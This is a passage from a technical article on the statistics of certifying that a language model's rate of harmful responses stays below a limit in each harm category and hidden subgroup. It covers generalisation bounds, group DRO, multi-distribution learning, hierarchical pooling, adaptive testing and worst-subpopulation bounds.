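for every group and every candidate, with each group's complexity computed on its own n_g prompts. In other words, it is K ordinary Rademacher bounds, each at confidence level δ/K. It does not let a small group borrow strength from a large one, which is the aim of a separate line of theory called multi-distribution learning. A corollary adds a further term for traffic that matches none of the mixtures in Q.

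### What the bound gives for rare harms

To get a number out of the theorem, someone has to put a value on the complexity. Lemma 3 of Mohri and colleagues does this with the VC dimension, d, the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no functions can label in every possible way. A threshold on a single score has d = 1. A filter that blocks a response when a weighted sum of 99 features is above an adjustable threshold has d = 100. For losses of −1 and +1, the lemma states that

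Rad ≤ √( 2s (d/N) ln(eN/d) ),

where s is the maximum skewness over Q.

Its proof reduces the infinite class to a finite list of failure patterns. Sauer's lemma shows that a class of dimension d can produce at most (eN/d)^d different patterns on N prompts. With d = 100 and N = 5,000, that is about 10^213 patterns, compared with 10^1505 for a class with no restrictions. Massart's lemma then bounds the complexity of any finite list, and the bound grows as the square root of the logarithm of the list's length.

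For this 99-feature filter and 5,000 prompts in a single group (s = 1), the lemma gives √(0.04 × 4.91), or 0.44, and the theorem doubles it to 0.89. Losses of −1 and +1 span twice the range of a failure rate, so the complexity term is 0.44 on the scale from 0 to 1. The last term adds 0.02, so a developer who trains the filter on these prompts and sees no failures can certify only that the failure rate is at most 46%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take nearly 4 billion prompts.

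A filter with 99 features is tiny by current standards. The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of neural networks generally increase with the number of parameters. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) describe the resulting bounds for modern language models as often trivial. Such a bound is called vacuous. It is true, but it might guarantee only that the failure rate is at most 100%.

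### Why faster rates help only partly

The bound is loose partly for the same reason as Hoeffding's inequality. The maximum in Rad_n runs over every candidate, including those that fail on half the prompts. These match random signs best, but a developer who wants a candidate with no failures would never pick them. A candidate that fails on only 0.1% of the prompts can score at most 0.001, whatever the signs are.

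Local Rademacher complexity uses this fact. It takes the maximum only over candidates with a failure rate below some level r, and finds the r at which the complexity of those candidates is about equal to r. Relative-deviation bounds reach a similar result by dividing each candidate's gap by the square root of its failure rate, which gives reliable candidates narrower margins. Both give a fast rate, meaning that after a clean result the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n instead of √(d/n).

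A standard version for candidates with no observed failures is

R(h) ≤ (2 / (n ln 2)) × [ d ln(2en/d) + ln(2/δ) ].

For the 99-feature filter and 5,000 prompts, this gives 33%, only slightly better than 46%. The advantage grows with the sample size. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3.5 million prompts, around a thousandth of the previous figure. That is still more than a thousand times the 2,995 that a filter fixed beforehand would need, because the bound must allow for all the failure patterns the filter could have fitted. The fast rate also depends on observing almost no failures. If the chosen candidate has an observed failure rate r̂, the bound again includes a term proportional to √(r̂d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

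### Small groups in trained networks

The bounds are too loose to certify anything here, but they predict that overfitting will be worst in the smallest groups. Sagawa and colleagues found this in three datasets in 2019. One was the set of bird pictures. Another was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the network had to recognise blond hair, and where the smallest group was blond men. The third was MultiNLI, in which the network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The smallest group there was sentence pairs in which the second follows from the first and the text contains a negation such as "never".

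| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy with group DRO and early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

All three networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group, so the low scores on new data were a failure of generalisation.

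As a remedy, Sagawa and colleagues studied group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a network to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group. On its own, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the bird dataset to 76.9% but did almost nothing on the other two datasets. When a network already fits every training example, no group has a high training loss left to reduce. Group DRO worked once they limited how closely the network could fit the data, either by penalising large weights or by stopping training early. Early stopping without group DRO did not help, and it left worst-group accuracy on the bird dataset at 6.7%.

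Even with a strong penalty on the weights, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest bird group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, to focus training on the groups with the largest expected gap. The form of this term comes from complexity bounds, but they chose C by trial and error, so the adjusted loss is not a guaranteed bound on test loss. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on the bird data, where average accuracy fell by about three points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

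A later paper, *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022), found that the adjustment helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA or MultiNLI. Even on Waterbirds, the square-root rule is only a rough guide. The largest group has about 3,500 pictures, so the rule predicts that the gap in the smallest group will be about eight times the gap in the largest, but the measured ratio was 15.

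They gained more by using separate data for the two stages of training. They trained a network on 70% of the examples, then used group DRO to retrain only its last layer on the other 30%. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, compared with 75.2% when they retrained the layer on examples the network had already trained on. On CelebA the figures were 90.6% and 69.2%. Retraining only the last layer also keeps the class of candidate models small.

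Nguyen and colleagues prove a Rademacher bound for this last layer, group by group, but say it is most likely not informative. A rough calculation supports them. The smallest group in their Waterbirds retraining set had 18 pictures. Even if the weights and each picture's features have a length of only 1, the bound allows a gap of about 2.4 in the logistic loss, while guessing at random has a loss of 0.69.

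The most recent theory has the same dependence on small groups. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) studies the use of validation data to tune the settings of group DRO. Tuning k continuous settings adds a term of order √(k ln ρ / n_min) to the bound, where n_min is the size of the smallest validation group and ρ measures how sharply the trained model responds to the settings. If each group has its own setting, k grows with the number of groups. The theorem bounds only the tuned model's excess risk relative to a reference model and leaves the constants unspecified, so it cannot certify a failure rate.

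Their experiments also show that a good worst-group score may not hold when the makeup of a group changes. They trained and tuned on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.2%, and their method's was 82.8%.

### Measuring what the model learned from the data

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the size of the model class with a measure of how much the data changed the developer's choice of model. The developer fixes a prior distribution P over models before seeing the data. Training produces a second distribution, Q, from which the developer draws the final model h. The penalty is roughly ln(Q(h)/P(h)), which is large if training made h much more likely. A network with billions of parameters can have a small penalty if training hardly changed it.

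A uniform prior over a list of 100 configurations gives each a probability of 1/100, so the penalty for choosing any one of them is ln 100, or about 4.6. Each unit of penalty requires about 1/ε more prompts, so for ε = 0.1% the penalty adds about 4,600 prompts, which matches the difference between 2,995 and 7,598 up to rounding.

Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, extend the approach to subgroups. They start from a reference share for each group and let an adversarial reweighting raise any share by a factor of up to 1/α. With 12 categories, equal reference shares and α = 1/12, all the weight can fall on one category, so the resulting risk R is the worst-group risk. If no other limit applies to the reweighting, their bound for a single trained model is

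kl(R̂, R) ≤ average over groups of [ ln⁺(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2K√n_g/δ) ] / (α n_g),

where R̂ is the observed risk and ln⁺ is the logarithm with negative values set to zero. The left-hand side is a measure of distance between two failure rates, a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) for rates a and b. If the observed rate is zero, it equals −ln(1 − R), or about R, so this is a fast-rate bound.

Certifying 0.1% with this bound would still take about 145,000 prompts per category, even if training moved the model so little that the first logarithm were zero and the model had no failures in any of the 12 categories. Most of this number comes from the last step of the proof, where the factor 1/α multiplies an average over all the groups. Using the separate inequality for each group from earlier in the proof reduces the number to about 10,800. Atbir and colleagues designed the bound for less extreme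 reweightings, and it gets tighter as α rises. They tested it on small neural networks and four datasets with unequal classes, using half the training data to learn the prior and only the other half to compute the bound.

Compression bounds are a special case that suits language models. The prior gives a higher probability to models with short descriptions, so a change to the model that takes C bits to write down has a penalty of about C ln 2. A short update cannot store the answers to many training prompts. Zhu and colleagues use a compression bound to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a model with 4 billion parameters after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They train a large update, then train a much smaller one to imitate it, and round each of the smaller update's few parameters to one of five values. The small update retains 84–97%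 of the larger one's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is 9–51% above that of the original model and within 6–11% of the compressed model's actual accuracy.

That is an impressive result for a network of this size, and it uses the training prompts, with no separate test set. In principle, harm labels could replace correctness, because the reward in the bound need not be the one used in training. But a margin of six points is far too wide for a limit of 0.1%, and the bound covers the average over all prompts, not the worst category. A faster rate would not narrow the margin enough. In three of the four domains, with around half a million training prompts each, the penalty for generalising to new prompts was 7–8%, which implies an update of a few thousand bits. At 0.1%, each bit requires about 700 prompts even with a fast rate, so 3,000 bits would add about 2 million prompts in each category.

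### Testing the chosen system on new prompts

Zhu and colleagues note that the compression penalty disappears on labelled data that did not influence the choice of model. They state this for data from a different distribution, where a Hoeffding term remains, but it also holds for new prompts from the same categories. With yes-or-no labels, the exact binomial bound replaces Hoeffding's, and the requirement returns to 2,995 prompts per category, even if the developer compared a million system prompts or trained every weight in the model.

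A developer with 7,598 prompts per category can therefore either test 100 configurations on all of them and certify every configuration that has no failures, or use 4,603 to pick one system by any method and the remaining 2,995 to certify it. The second option certifies only one system, so if that system fails, the developer has no certified alternative.

A good system is also more likely to pass the smaller final test. The system that fails on one prompt in 10,000 has a 3% chance of passing in all 12 categories with 2,995 prompts in each, but only about a one in 9,000 chance with 7,598. Even if the developer has 100 equally good configurations that fail independently, the chance that any of them passes the larger test is only about 1%.

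Using the same prompts to choose and certify a system makes most sense when there are few candidates. A developer with two finished systems can test both on 3,688 prompts per category, 693 more than one system would need, and certify each one that passes. A separate set of 693 prompts would rarely show which of two systems with failure rates near 0.1% is safer, because each would fail less than once on average. When the developer has trained a filter or a model on the data, certifying it on new prompts takes far fewer prompts than any of the complexity bounds would. The prompts count as new only until the developer changes the system in response to the results.

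## Can harm categories share test data?

Certifying a frozen model in 12 categories takes 35,940 prompts, because each category needs 2,995 of its own. The total would be much lower if responses to fraud prompts also counted as evidence about the weapons category. Similar sharing does work in training. Multi-distribution learning finds one rule that does nearly as well as possible on the worst of several distributions, and it takes little more data than learning a rule for one of them.

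### Learning one filter for K groups

Suppose a developer wants to train one harm filter for K groups, choosing from a class with VC dimension d. The filter's worst-group error rate should be within ε of the lowest worst-group error rate that any filter in the class can reach. Collecting the data for every group in advance takes about dK/ε² labelled examples. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that about (d + K)/ε² are enough if the developer can decide during training which group to sample next. With d = 100, 12 groups and ε = 1%, the total falls from 12 million to 1.1 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Peng (2023) independently reached almost the same rate in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*. Both papers answered a question that Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) posed in *Open Problem*.

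Choosing what to sample helps because some groups need far more data than others, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives an example. With K = 100 and d = 10,000, again ignoring constants, one group needs 10,000 examples, ten groups need 1,000 each and the other 89 need 100 each. A developer who has to collect everything at once must take 10,000 from every group, or a million in total. If the developer can go back for more, they can take 100 from each group, then 1,000 from each of the 11 still unsolved, then 10,000 from the last one, for a total of 31,000.

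### The algorithm as a game

Both algorithms treat training as a game between a learner, who picks filters, and an adversary, who moves weight towards the groups where those filters do worst. All groups start with weight 1/K. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, each round has four steps:

1. If any group's weight has at least doubled since the last collection, the learner collects more training examples, in proportion to the highest weight each group has had so far.
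2. The learner picks the filter with the lowest weighted error on all the examples collected so far.
3. The adversary draws a few fresh examples from every group and measures the filter's error rate r_g in each.
4. The adversary multiplies each group's weight by e^(ηr_g), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

The weight on a group with a 30% error rate therefore grows by a factor of e^(0.2η) in that round relative to the weight on a group with a 10% error rate. The algorithm stops after a number of rounds proportional to ln(K/δ)/ε². Its output is a random choice among the filters from all the rounds.

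To see why this works, let OPT be the lowest worst-group error in the class. The filter that reaches it has an error rate of at most OPT in every group, and so on every mixture of groups. The learner's filter h_t is nearly the best for the current mixture, so its weighted error is at most about OPT too. For the adversary, Peng uses a standard result about such weight updates: over T rounds, the average weighted error comes within 2√(ln K / T) of the average error in whichever group did worst. Putting the two together gives, for every group g,

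average of R_g(h_t) over the rounds ≤ OPT + 2√(ln K / T) + a small learning error.

The left-hand side is the error rate of a filter, drawn at random from the rounds, in group g. With enough rounds, this error rate is at most OPT + ε in every group.

The hard part is limiting the amount of data. Drawing new training data in each of about 1/ε² rounds would take (d + K)/ε⁴ examples. Zhang and colleagues reuse old examples, so their total depends on the sum of the highest weights the groups ever reach. They prove that this sum never exceeds a logarithmic factor, which rules out the case where every group in turn takes nearly all the weight and the sum comes close to K. Peng runs a cruder version of the algorithm inside each round to find a filter that is not very bad in any group. The error rates then span a narrower range, so fewer rounds are enough. Repeating this step reduces the number of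 examples needed from the order of 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³ and on towards 1/ε².

These results describe how the number of examples needed grows with d and K, but they are not a practical guide to how many to collect. With the constants Zhang and colleagues give, the 12-group case would need about 700 trillion examples.

### Why a near-optimal filter still needs testing

The algorithm guarantees only a small excess risk, so the filter it returns may still fail often if every filter in the class does. Its output is also random, and Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a single filter from the class with the same guarantee can take about dK/ε² examples, which removes the reduction in test data. A service that keeps the random choice would have to pick a filter at random for each request. If half of the filters miss a particular harmful response, a user who tries five times has a 97% chance of getting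 it through.

Adaptive sampling saves data by keeping d from being multiplied by K. The number of prompts needed to test a finished filter doesn't depend on d, so adaptive sampling doesn't reduce it, and the developer still needs 2,995 new prompts in each category.

Sharing data also doesn't help much when a category has few examples. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies training with a fixed number of examples n_g from each group. It bounds the excess risk in group g by a term of order 1/n_min + 1/√n_g, up to a logarithmic factor. The smallest group no longer holds large groups back much, but its own guarantee is no better than it would be if trained on its data alone.

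### Testing K groups costs K times as much

Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) show in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* that knowing the same filter is the best in every group does not reduce the test data needed. They assume that one unknown filter f* is the best in all K groups, but that the labels are noisy, as they are when human raters disagree. On any input, the label differs from f*'s answer with probability at most η < 1/2. The learner may even return a different filter for each group.

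With a single group and a constant noise rate, about d/ε examples are enough, so (d + K)/ε would be a natural guess for K groups. At a noise rate of 1/4, they prove that the true minimum is of order

d/ε + K × min(1/ε², d/ε).

The second term comes from a testing problem. A tester receives a finished filter for one group and must decide whether its error rate is close to the unavoidable 25% (at most 25% + ε/12) or at least 25% + ε. Counting errors takes about 1/ε² examples because the two rates are so close. The tester can also learn a near-copy of f* from about d/ε examples and compare the two filters on about 1/ε new ones. The comparison needs so few examples because a noisy label adds equally to both filters' error counts wherever they agree. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no method needs far fewer examples than the better of these two.

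For K groups, they construct a case where the filters are fine everywhere except possibly in one group, on a small hidden set of inputs. Data from the other groups contain no information about that set. The tester doesn't know which group to suspect and so has to examine all of them thoroughly, even when free to choose each sample in the light of earlier ones. Testing every group separately is therefore optimal, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Learning is no cheaper, because anyone with a learning algorithm can turn it into a tester with about K/ε further examples. (The proof for learning requires d and 1/ε to be at least 40 million, so this too is a result about growth.)

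A noise rate of 25% is far from the situation in a test for rare harms. Their upper bound shows what happens at lower rates. If η* is the lowest achievable worst-group error, the number of examples is at most of order

d/(ε(1 − 2η)) + K(ε + η*)/ε².

For ε = 0.1%, the testing term per group is as follows, before constants and logarithms:

| Lowest achievable worst-group error (η*) | Testing examples per group |
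| --- | --- |
| 25% | 251,000 |
| 1% | 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 |

When η* is near zero, the term falls to K/ε, which grows with 1/ε as the exact binomial requirement does. So when failures are rare, each group needs far fewer test examples than the lower bound suggests, but each of the K groups still needs its own test.

### Pooling categories in a statistical model

The theorems so far allow the groups to differ in any way. Statisticians often assume instead that groups resemble one another. A hierarchical model treats the categories' failure rates as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the data and uses it to adjust each category's estimate. *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), recommends such models for AI evaluations, especially those with fewer than 20 data points. It notes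 that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

For normally distributed data, the adjusted estimate for a category is an average of its own mean, weighted by n/σ², and the overall mean, weighted by 1/τ², where n is the number of test results in the category, σ² is the variance within a category and τ² is the variance between categories. The adjustment multiplies the interval's width by √(τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)), so small categories gain most. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that one such model's estimates of how reasoning affects performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a standard resampling method, which is a good reason to use these models to estimate typical performance.

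Bounding the failure rate of the worst category is a different problem. In the earlier test with eleven categories of 10,000 prompts and one of 50, suppose the model fails about ten times in each large category, with counts between 3 and 20. A distribution of failure rates with a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.05% fits these results well. Using it as the prior for the small category is like starting that category with 4 failures in 4,000 imaginary prompts. If all 50 real responses are harmless, the pooled 95% upper bound on the category's failure rate is 0.19%, compared with 5.8% from its own data alone.

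Suppose the small category is atypical and its true failure rate is 3%. The model would still pass all 50 prompts in 22% of tests. In those tests the pooled bound is about a sixteenth of the true rate, so it is wrong in at least 22% of tests instead of 5%. The bound from the category's own 50 prompts would have been correct. A full hierarchical model re-estimates the spread between categories, so a few failures would widen its interval, but a test with no failures would not.

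Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, explain that hierarchical intervals contain the true value about as often as they should on average across groups, but too rarely for groups far from the average and too often for those near it. The worst category is likely to be far from the average.

The testers could allow for an atypical category in the prior. If they give it a 10% chance of having a 3% failure rate, the upper bound after 50 clean responses is still about 0.2%. If they give it a 20% chance, the bound rises to 3%. The testers cannot tell from 50 prompts which prior is right. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using a set of priors instead of one, which at least shows how much the bound depends on the prior. With both priors in the set, the testers would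 have to report 3%.

Testers can borrow information from other groups and still keep the stated error rate for every group. Yu and Hoff do this by moving the allowance for error from one end of the interval to the other, depending on what the other groups suggest. In one of their examples, the intervals are about 15% narrower on average for a typical group, but they can be much wider for an atypical one. For the corresponding tests, *Smaller p-values via indirect information* (2019) shows that the p-value can at best be half the usual one. At a limit of 0.1%, halving the p-value saves 693 prompts. Testers already save that many by using a one-sided bound instead of a two-sided one, so borrowing information gives a one-sided certificate no further saving.

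### Moving prompts between categories during the test

Testers can also keep the categories separate and decide where to send the next prompts as results come in. Most methods send them where results vary most. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses predicted variance to estimate a model's overall score. In its experiments, dividing prompts between groups equally or by group size reduced error by only about 10% compared with simple random sampling, so most of the benefit came from the variance information.

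Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, minimise the largest estimation error instead of the average. They divide B calls to a judge among K items and obtain a worst-case error of order √((σ_1² + … + σ_K²)/B), where σ_i² is the variance of the judge's scores for item i. If the same method were applied to twelve harm categories, and a model failed on 20% of prompts in one and 0.01% in each of the others, an equal split would need about 12 times as many prompts to measure the worst category equally well.

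A certificate needs almost the opposite allocation. These methods would send few further prompts to a category without failures, because it has no observed variance, but only more prompts can lower that category's upper bound. *Explore, Refine, then Commit*, which studies estimating the means of several groups, proves that a penalty for very small variances is unavoidable in this kind of allocation. Results also lose their stated confidence if testers select categories based on those results. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) makes this point about groups that stand out for a high average, and it applies equally to a category that testers stop examining because its first results were good.

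Adaptive testing does save prompts when a model fails often in some category, because the zero-failure rule lets testers stop at the first harmful response. If they rotate through the categories, they will usually reject a model with a 20% failure rate in one category within about 60 prompts, instead of running all 35,940. This doesn't increase the chance of issuing a false certificate, because testers stop early only to refuse one.

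A second test can also help good but imperfect models, if the testers plan for it. Suppose they test each category on up to 3,688 prompts and stop at the first failure. A category with a failure gets a second test on about 8,760 new prompts, of which up to three may fail. A category above the 0.1% limit has at most a 2.5% chance of passing each stage, so its total chance of passing is at most 5%. A model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 passes in all 12 categories just over 95% of the time and uses about 69,000 prompts on average. The fixed plan that allows three failures per category uses 93,000 prompts and passes the same model 91% of the time.

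No sampling plan can certify a perfect model with fewer than 2,995 prompts per category. The model's responses are all harmless, so testers never have a reason to prefer one category over another.

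## What if the worst group is not a named category?

A certificate for the self-harm category limits the overall failure rate on self-harm prompts. Suppose 1% of those prompts are in Swahili, and the model fails on 10% of them and on nothing else. Its failure rate for the category is 0.01 × 10%, or 0.1%, which meets the limit used so far, even though one in ten Swahili prompts in the category gets a harmful response. The hidden subgroup could also be a phrasing or a narrow topic.

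Reporting results for more named groups may not reveal the worst group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that accepts all the black men and white women and nobody else. Its acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, black people and white people, so reporting results separately by race and by sex would not show that it rejects every black woman and every white man. Similarly, a safety test that reports results separately by language and by phrasing can miss a combination of the two that often fails.

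### The worst 1% of prompts

Testers could instead ask about every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the category. If the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, the worst subpopulation is easy to work out. Let R be the category's failure rate. If R is at least α, some subpopulation of share α consists entirely of failing prompts. If R is smaller, the worst choice takes all the failing prompts and fills up the rest with harmless ones. The highest possible failure rate is therefore

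min(1, R/α).

With R = 0.1% and α = 1%, this is 10%, as in the Swahili example.

In finance, the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves the formula above for classifiers that are either right or wrong on each example. A deterministic classifier with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest CVaR, so training for an unnamed worst group brings no improvement in CVaR.

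The formula can be too pessimistic for a model whose responses to the same prompt vary. Model A from the first section always fails on 2% of prompts, so its failure rate on its worst 1% is 100%. Model B fails 2% of the time on every prompt, so its failure rate on its worst 1% is only 2%. Zhai and colleagues use this effect by choosing at random between several classifiers. If five classifiers are each 90% accurate and at least four of them are right on every example, the error rate in the worst 10% falls from 100% to 20%. Users could still get past a randomly chosen harm filter by retrying.

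R/α is still an upper limit when the model's responses are random. An ordinary certificate of 0.1% therefore guarantees a failure rate of at most 10% in every subpopulation that makes up 1% of the category, and at most 1% in every subpopulation that makes up 10%.

### What it costs to cover every subgroup

To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.1% in every 1% subpopulation this way, testers have to bound the category's overall rate at 0.001%. That takes 299,572 prompts without a failure, 100 times the usual number.

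No passive test can do much better. A model that fails slightly more than 0.1% of the time in some hidden 1% of prompts has an overall failure rate of about 0.001%. The probability that it has no failures in a test of n prompts is about 0.99999^n, so the earlier argument about perfect and flawed models gives the same minimum number of prompts. Knowing the subgroup would not change that number if testers kept drawing from the whole category, because only one prompt in 100 would belong to the subgroup. If they drew from the subgroup directly, they would need only 2,995 prompts.

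*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result about prediction intervals. Its example is a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges are right for 95% of patients, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25. Earlier work had shown that 95% accuracy for each individual patient is impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the ranges are infinitely wide on average.

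Barber and colleagues therefore ask for 95% accuracy only in subgroups that make up at least 10% of patients. The doctor can achieve this by giving ranges wide enough to be right for 99.5% of all patients, because even if the other 0.5% were all in one such subgroup, they would be at most 5% of it. Such ranges are much wider than necessary for most patients. The paper's main theorem is that no method that works for every distribution can do essentially better.

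Assumptions about the data can help avoid this problem. If outcomes vary smoothly with the patient's characteristics, for example, methods that average over similar patients become accurate for individuals as the sample grows. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes a method by Zhang and Candès that assumes the prediction errors follow a mixture of distributions.

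For yes-or-no outcomes, Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a lower limit on the width of any interval for the outcome's probability given the input. Models A and B illustrate the difficulty, since both produce the same kind of data if each prompt appears once. Unlike doctors, testers of language models can send the same prompt again. If they rerun the prompts that failed, model A fails on all of them and model B on about 2%.

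### Limiting the permitted groups

Once a model has some failures, dividing its overall failure rate by α gives a very loose bound. If a model fails 0.1% of the time in every subgroup, the bound for 1% subpopulations (α = 0.01) stays at 10% however many prompts the testers draw. They can get much closer to the true rate by deciding beforehand which groups count.

Suppose each prompt has ten yes-or-no tags, such as "in English", "role-play" or "mentions a child". A group can require a tag, exclude it or ignore it, which makes 3^10, or 59,049, possible groups. In a test of a million prompts, a group with a 1% share contains 10,000. If ten of those fail, the exact binomial bound on the group's failure rate is about 0.35%, even after a Bonferroni correction for all 59,049 groups. Dividing the overall failure rate by the group's share would give a bound of more than 10%.

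The group labels have to be accurate, which can be expensive. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) trains one model to predict missing group labels, then uses its predictions to train another for worst-group performance. The paper's bound still depends on how many examples in the smallest group have real labels.

A class of groups can also be infinite, for example if a group contains all prompts for which a weighted sum of features is above a threshold. The bound then depends on the class's VC dimension, d, and on the smallest share that a permitted group may have, γ. The derivation goes as follows:

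1. For one fixed group with n_G test prompts, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between true and observed failure rates to √(ln(1/δ) / (2n_G)).
2. To cover every group, compare the sample with an imaginary second sample, as in the proof of the Rademacher bound. Only the 2n prompts in the two samples then matter.
3. By Sauer's lemma, the groups can divide these prompts in at most (2en/d)^d different ways. A Bonferroni correction for all of them adds about d ln(2en/d) to ln(1/δ).
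4. A group with a share of at least γ contains roughly γn prompts or more.

With high probability, the gap is therefore at most of order

√( (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / (γn) )

for every permitted group at once, or √(d/(γn)) without the logarithms.

*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) proves a bound of this form that holds even when the model is chosen using the same data. A similar theorem by Kearns and colleagues bounds the gap multiplied by the group's share γ, so dividing by γ gives a bound of √(d/n)/γ on the gap itself. For a group with a 1% share, this is ten times the rate that Tosh and Hsu obtain.

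Tosh and Hsu also give a version of their bound that shrinks faster for groups with few failures, but its constants are large. For a frozen model that fails on 0.1% of prompts in every group and a class with d = 10, the bound for a group that makes up 1% of prompts would fall below 10% only after about 6 million prompts. A finite list of tagged groups is much more practical. If the test has no failures, neither approach improves on dividing the overall bound by the group's share, because the group's own results cannot give a smaller bound.

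Limiting the VC dimension also avoids the impossibility result for prediction intervals. Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest range required by any permitted group containing that patient. If d is small compared with γn/ln²n, these ranges are close to the best that a method of this type could produce if it knew the distribution. If the class can divide almost any 2n + 2 points in every possible way, the doctor again needs the 99.5% ranges, though this result is for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee.

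### Predicting where the model fails

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) consider only subpopulations defined by a chosen set of attributes Z, such as a prompt's language, length and topic. Let μ(Z) be the failure rate among prompts with attributes Z. The worst subpopulation of share α contains the prompts with the highest μ(Z), and its failure rate is the CVaR of μ(Z). For instance, if Z is only the language, the worst subpopulation cannot consist of hand-picked failures from many languages.

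Testers see individual failures but never μ(Z) itself, so the method estimates it in two stages:

1. On one part of the test data, train a model to predict the loss from Z.
2. On the rest, take the share α of prompts with the highest predictions and average those predictions. Then add the average difference between the actual and predicted losses for these prompts.

The second-stage correction raises the estimate if, for example, the predicted failure rate is 5% but the actual rate is 8%. The parts of the data then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of the results.

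Li and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even if the predictions improve more slowly. The result requires that the predictions approach the true μ(Z) somewhat faster than n^(−1/3) and that μ(Z) has a positive density at the cut-off for the worst share α. Rare harms may violate the density condition. If fewer than 1% of prompts can fail, the cut-off for the worst 1% is zero, which is also the value of μ(Z) for most of the other prompts.

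The resulting confidence intervals are accurate only in the limit of large samples. For a finite sample of n prompts, one theorem gives an error of order √(complexity/n)/α, where the complexity is a local Rademacher complexity of the class of predictors. Another theorem replaces the complexity with the predictor's error on held-out data, which suits neural networks, but adds a term proportional to n^(−1/4)/α. Even if the unspecified constant in that term were 1, reducing the term to 10% for α = 1% would take one trillion prompts.

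The method has been more useful for comparing models. Li and colleagues tested four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, on data from 4,788 patients. Simple linear regression did about as well as the more complex models, even in the worst 5% of patients. For all four models, however, the loss in that group was up to six times the average.

They also compared four neural networks that classify land use in satellite images. The networks had similar accuracy, 59–61%, on images from before 2013. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but a network based on the image-and-text model CLIP had the best worst-subpopulation estimate. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based network was 56% accurate, compared with 51–53% for the others. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate, compared with 31–33%.

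### Limiting how prompts are reweighted

Distributionally robust learning describes unnamed groups as weights. An adversary gives each example a weight L, with an average of 1, and tries to make the weighted loss as high as possible. If no weight may exceed 1/α, the result is the CVaR. The Cressie–Read divergences replace this cap with a budget,

average of (L^k − kL + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)) ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the size of the budget and a higher k makes large weights more expensive.

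For k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the adversary can move all the weight to any half of the prompts, or raise the weight of a few prompts much further. If a model always fails on 0.1% of prompts, the adversary can multiply their weight by about 33, which raises the failure rate to 3.3%. Capping the weights at 2 would also let the adversary move all the weight to any half of the prompts, but the failure rate would rise to only 0.2%.

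Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, study the model with the lowest worst-case risk on the training sample. They bound its excess risk by a term of order

n^(−1/(2k*)), where k* = k/(k − 1).

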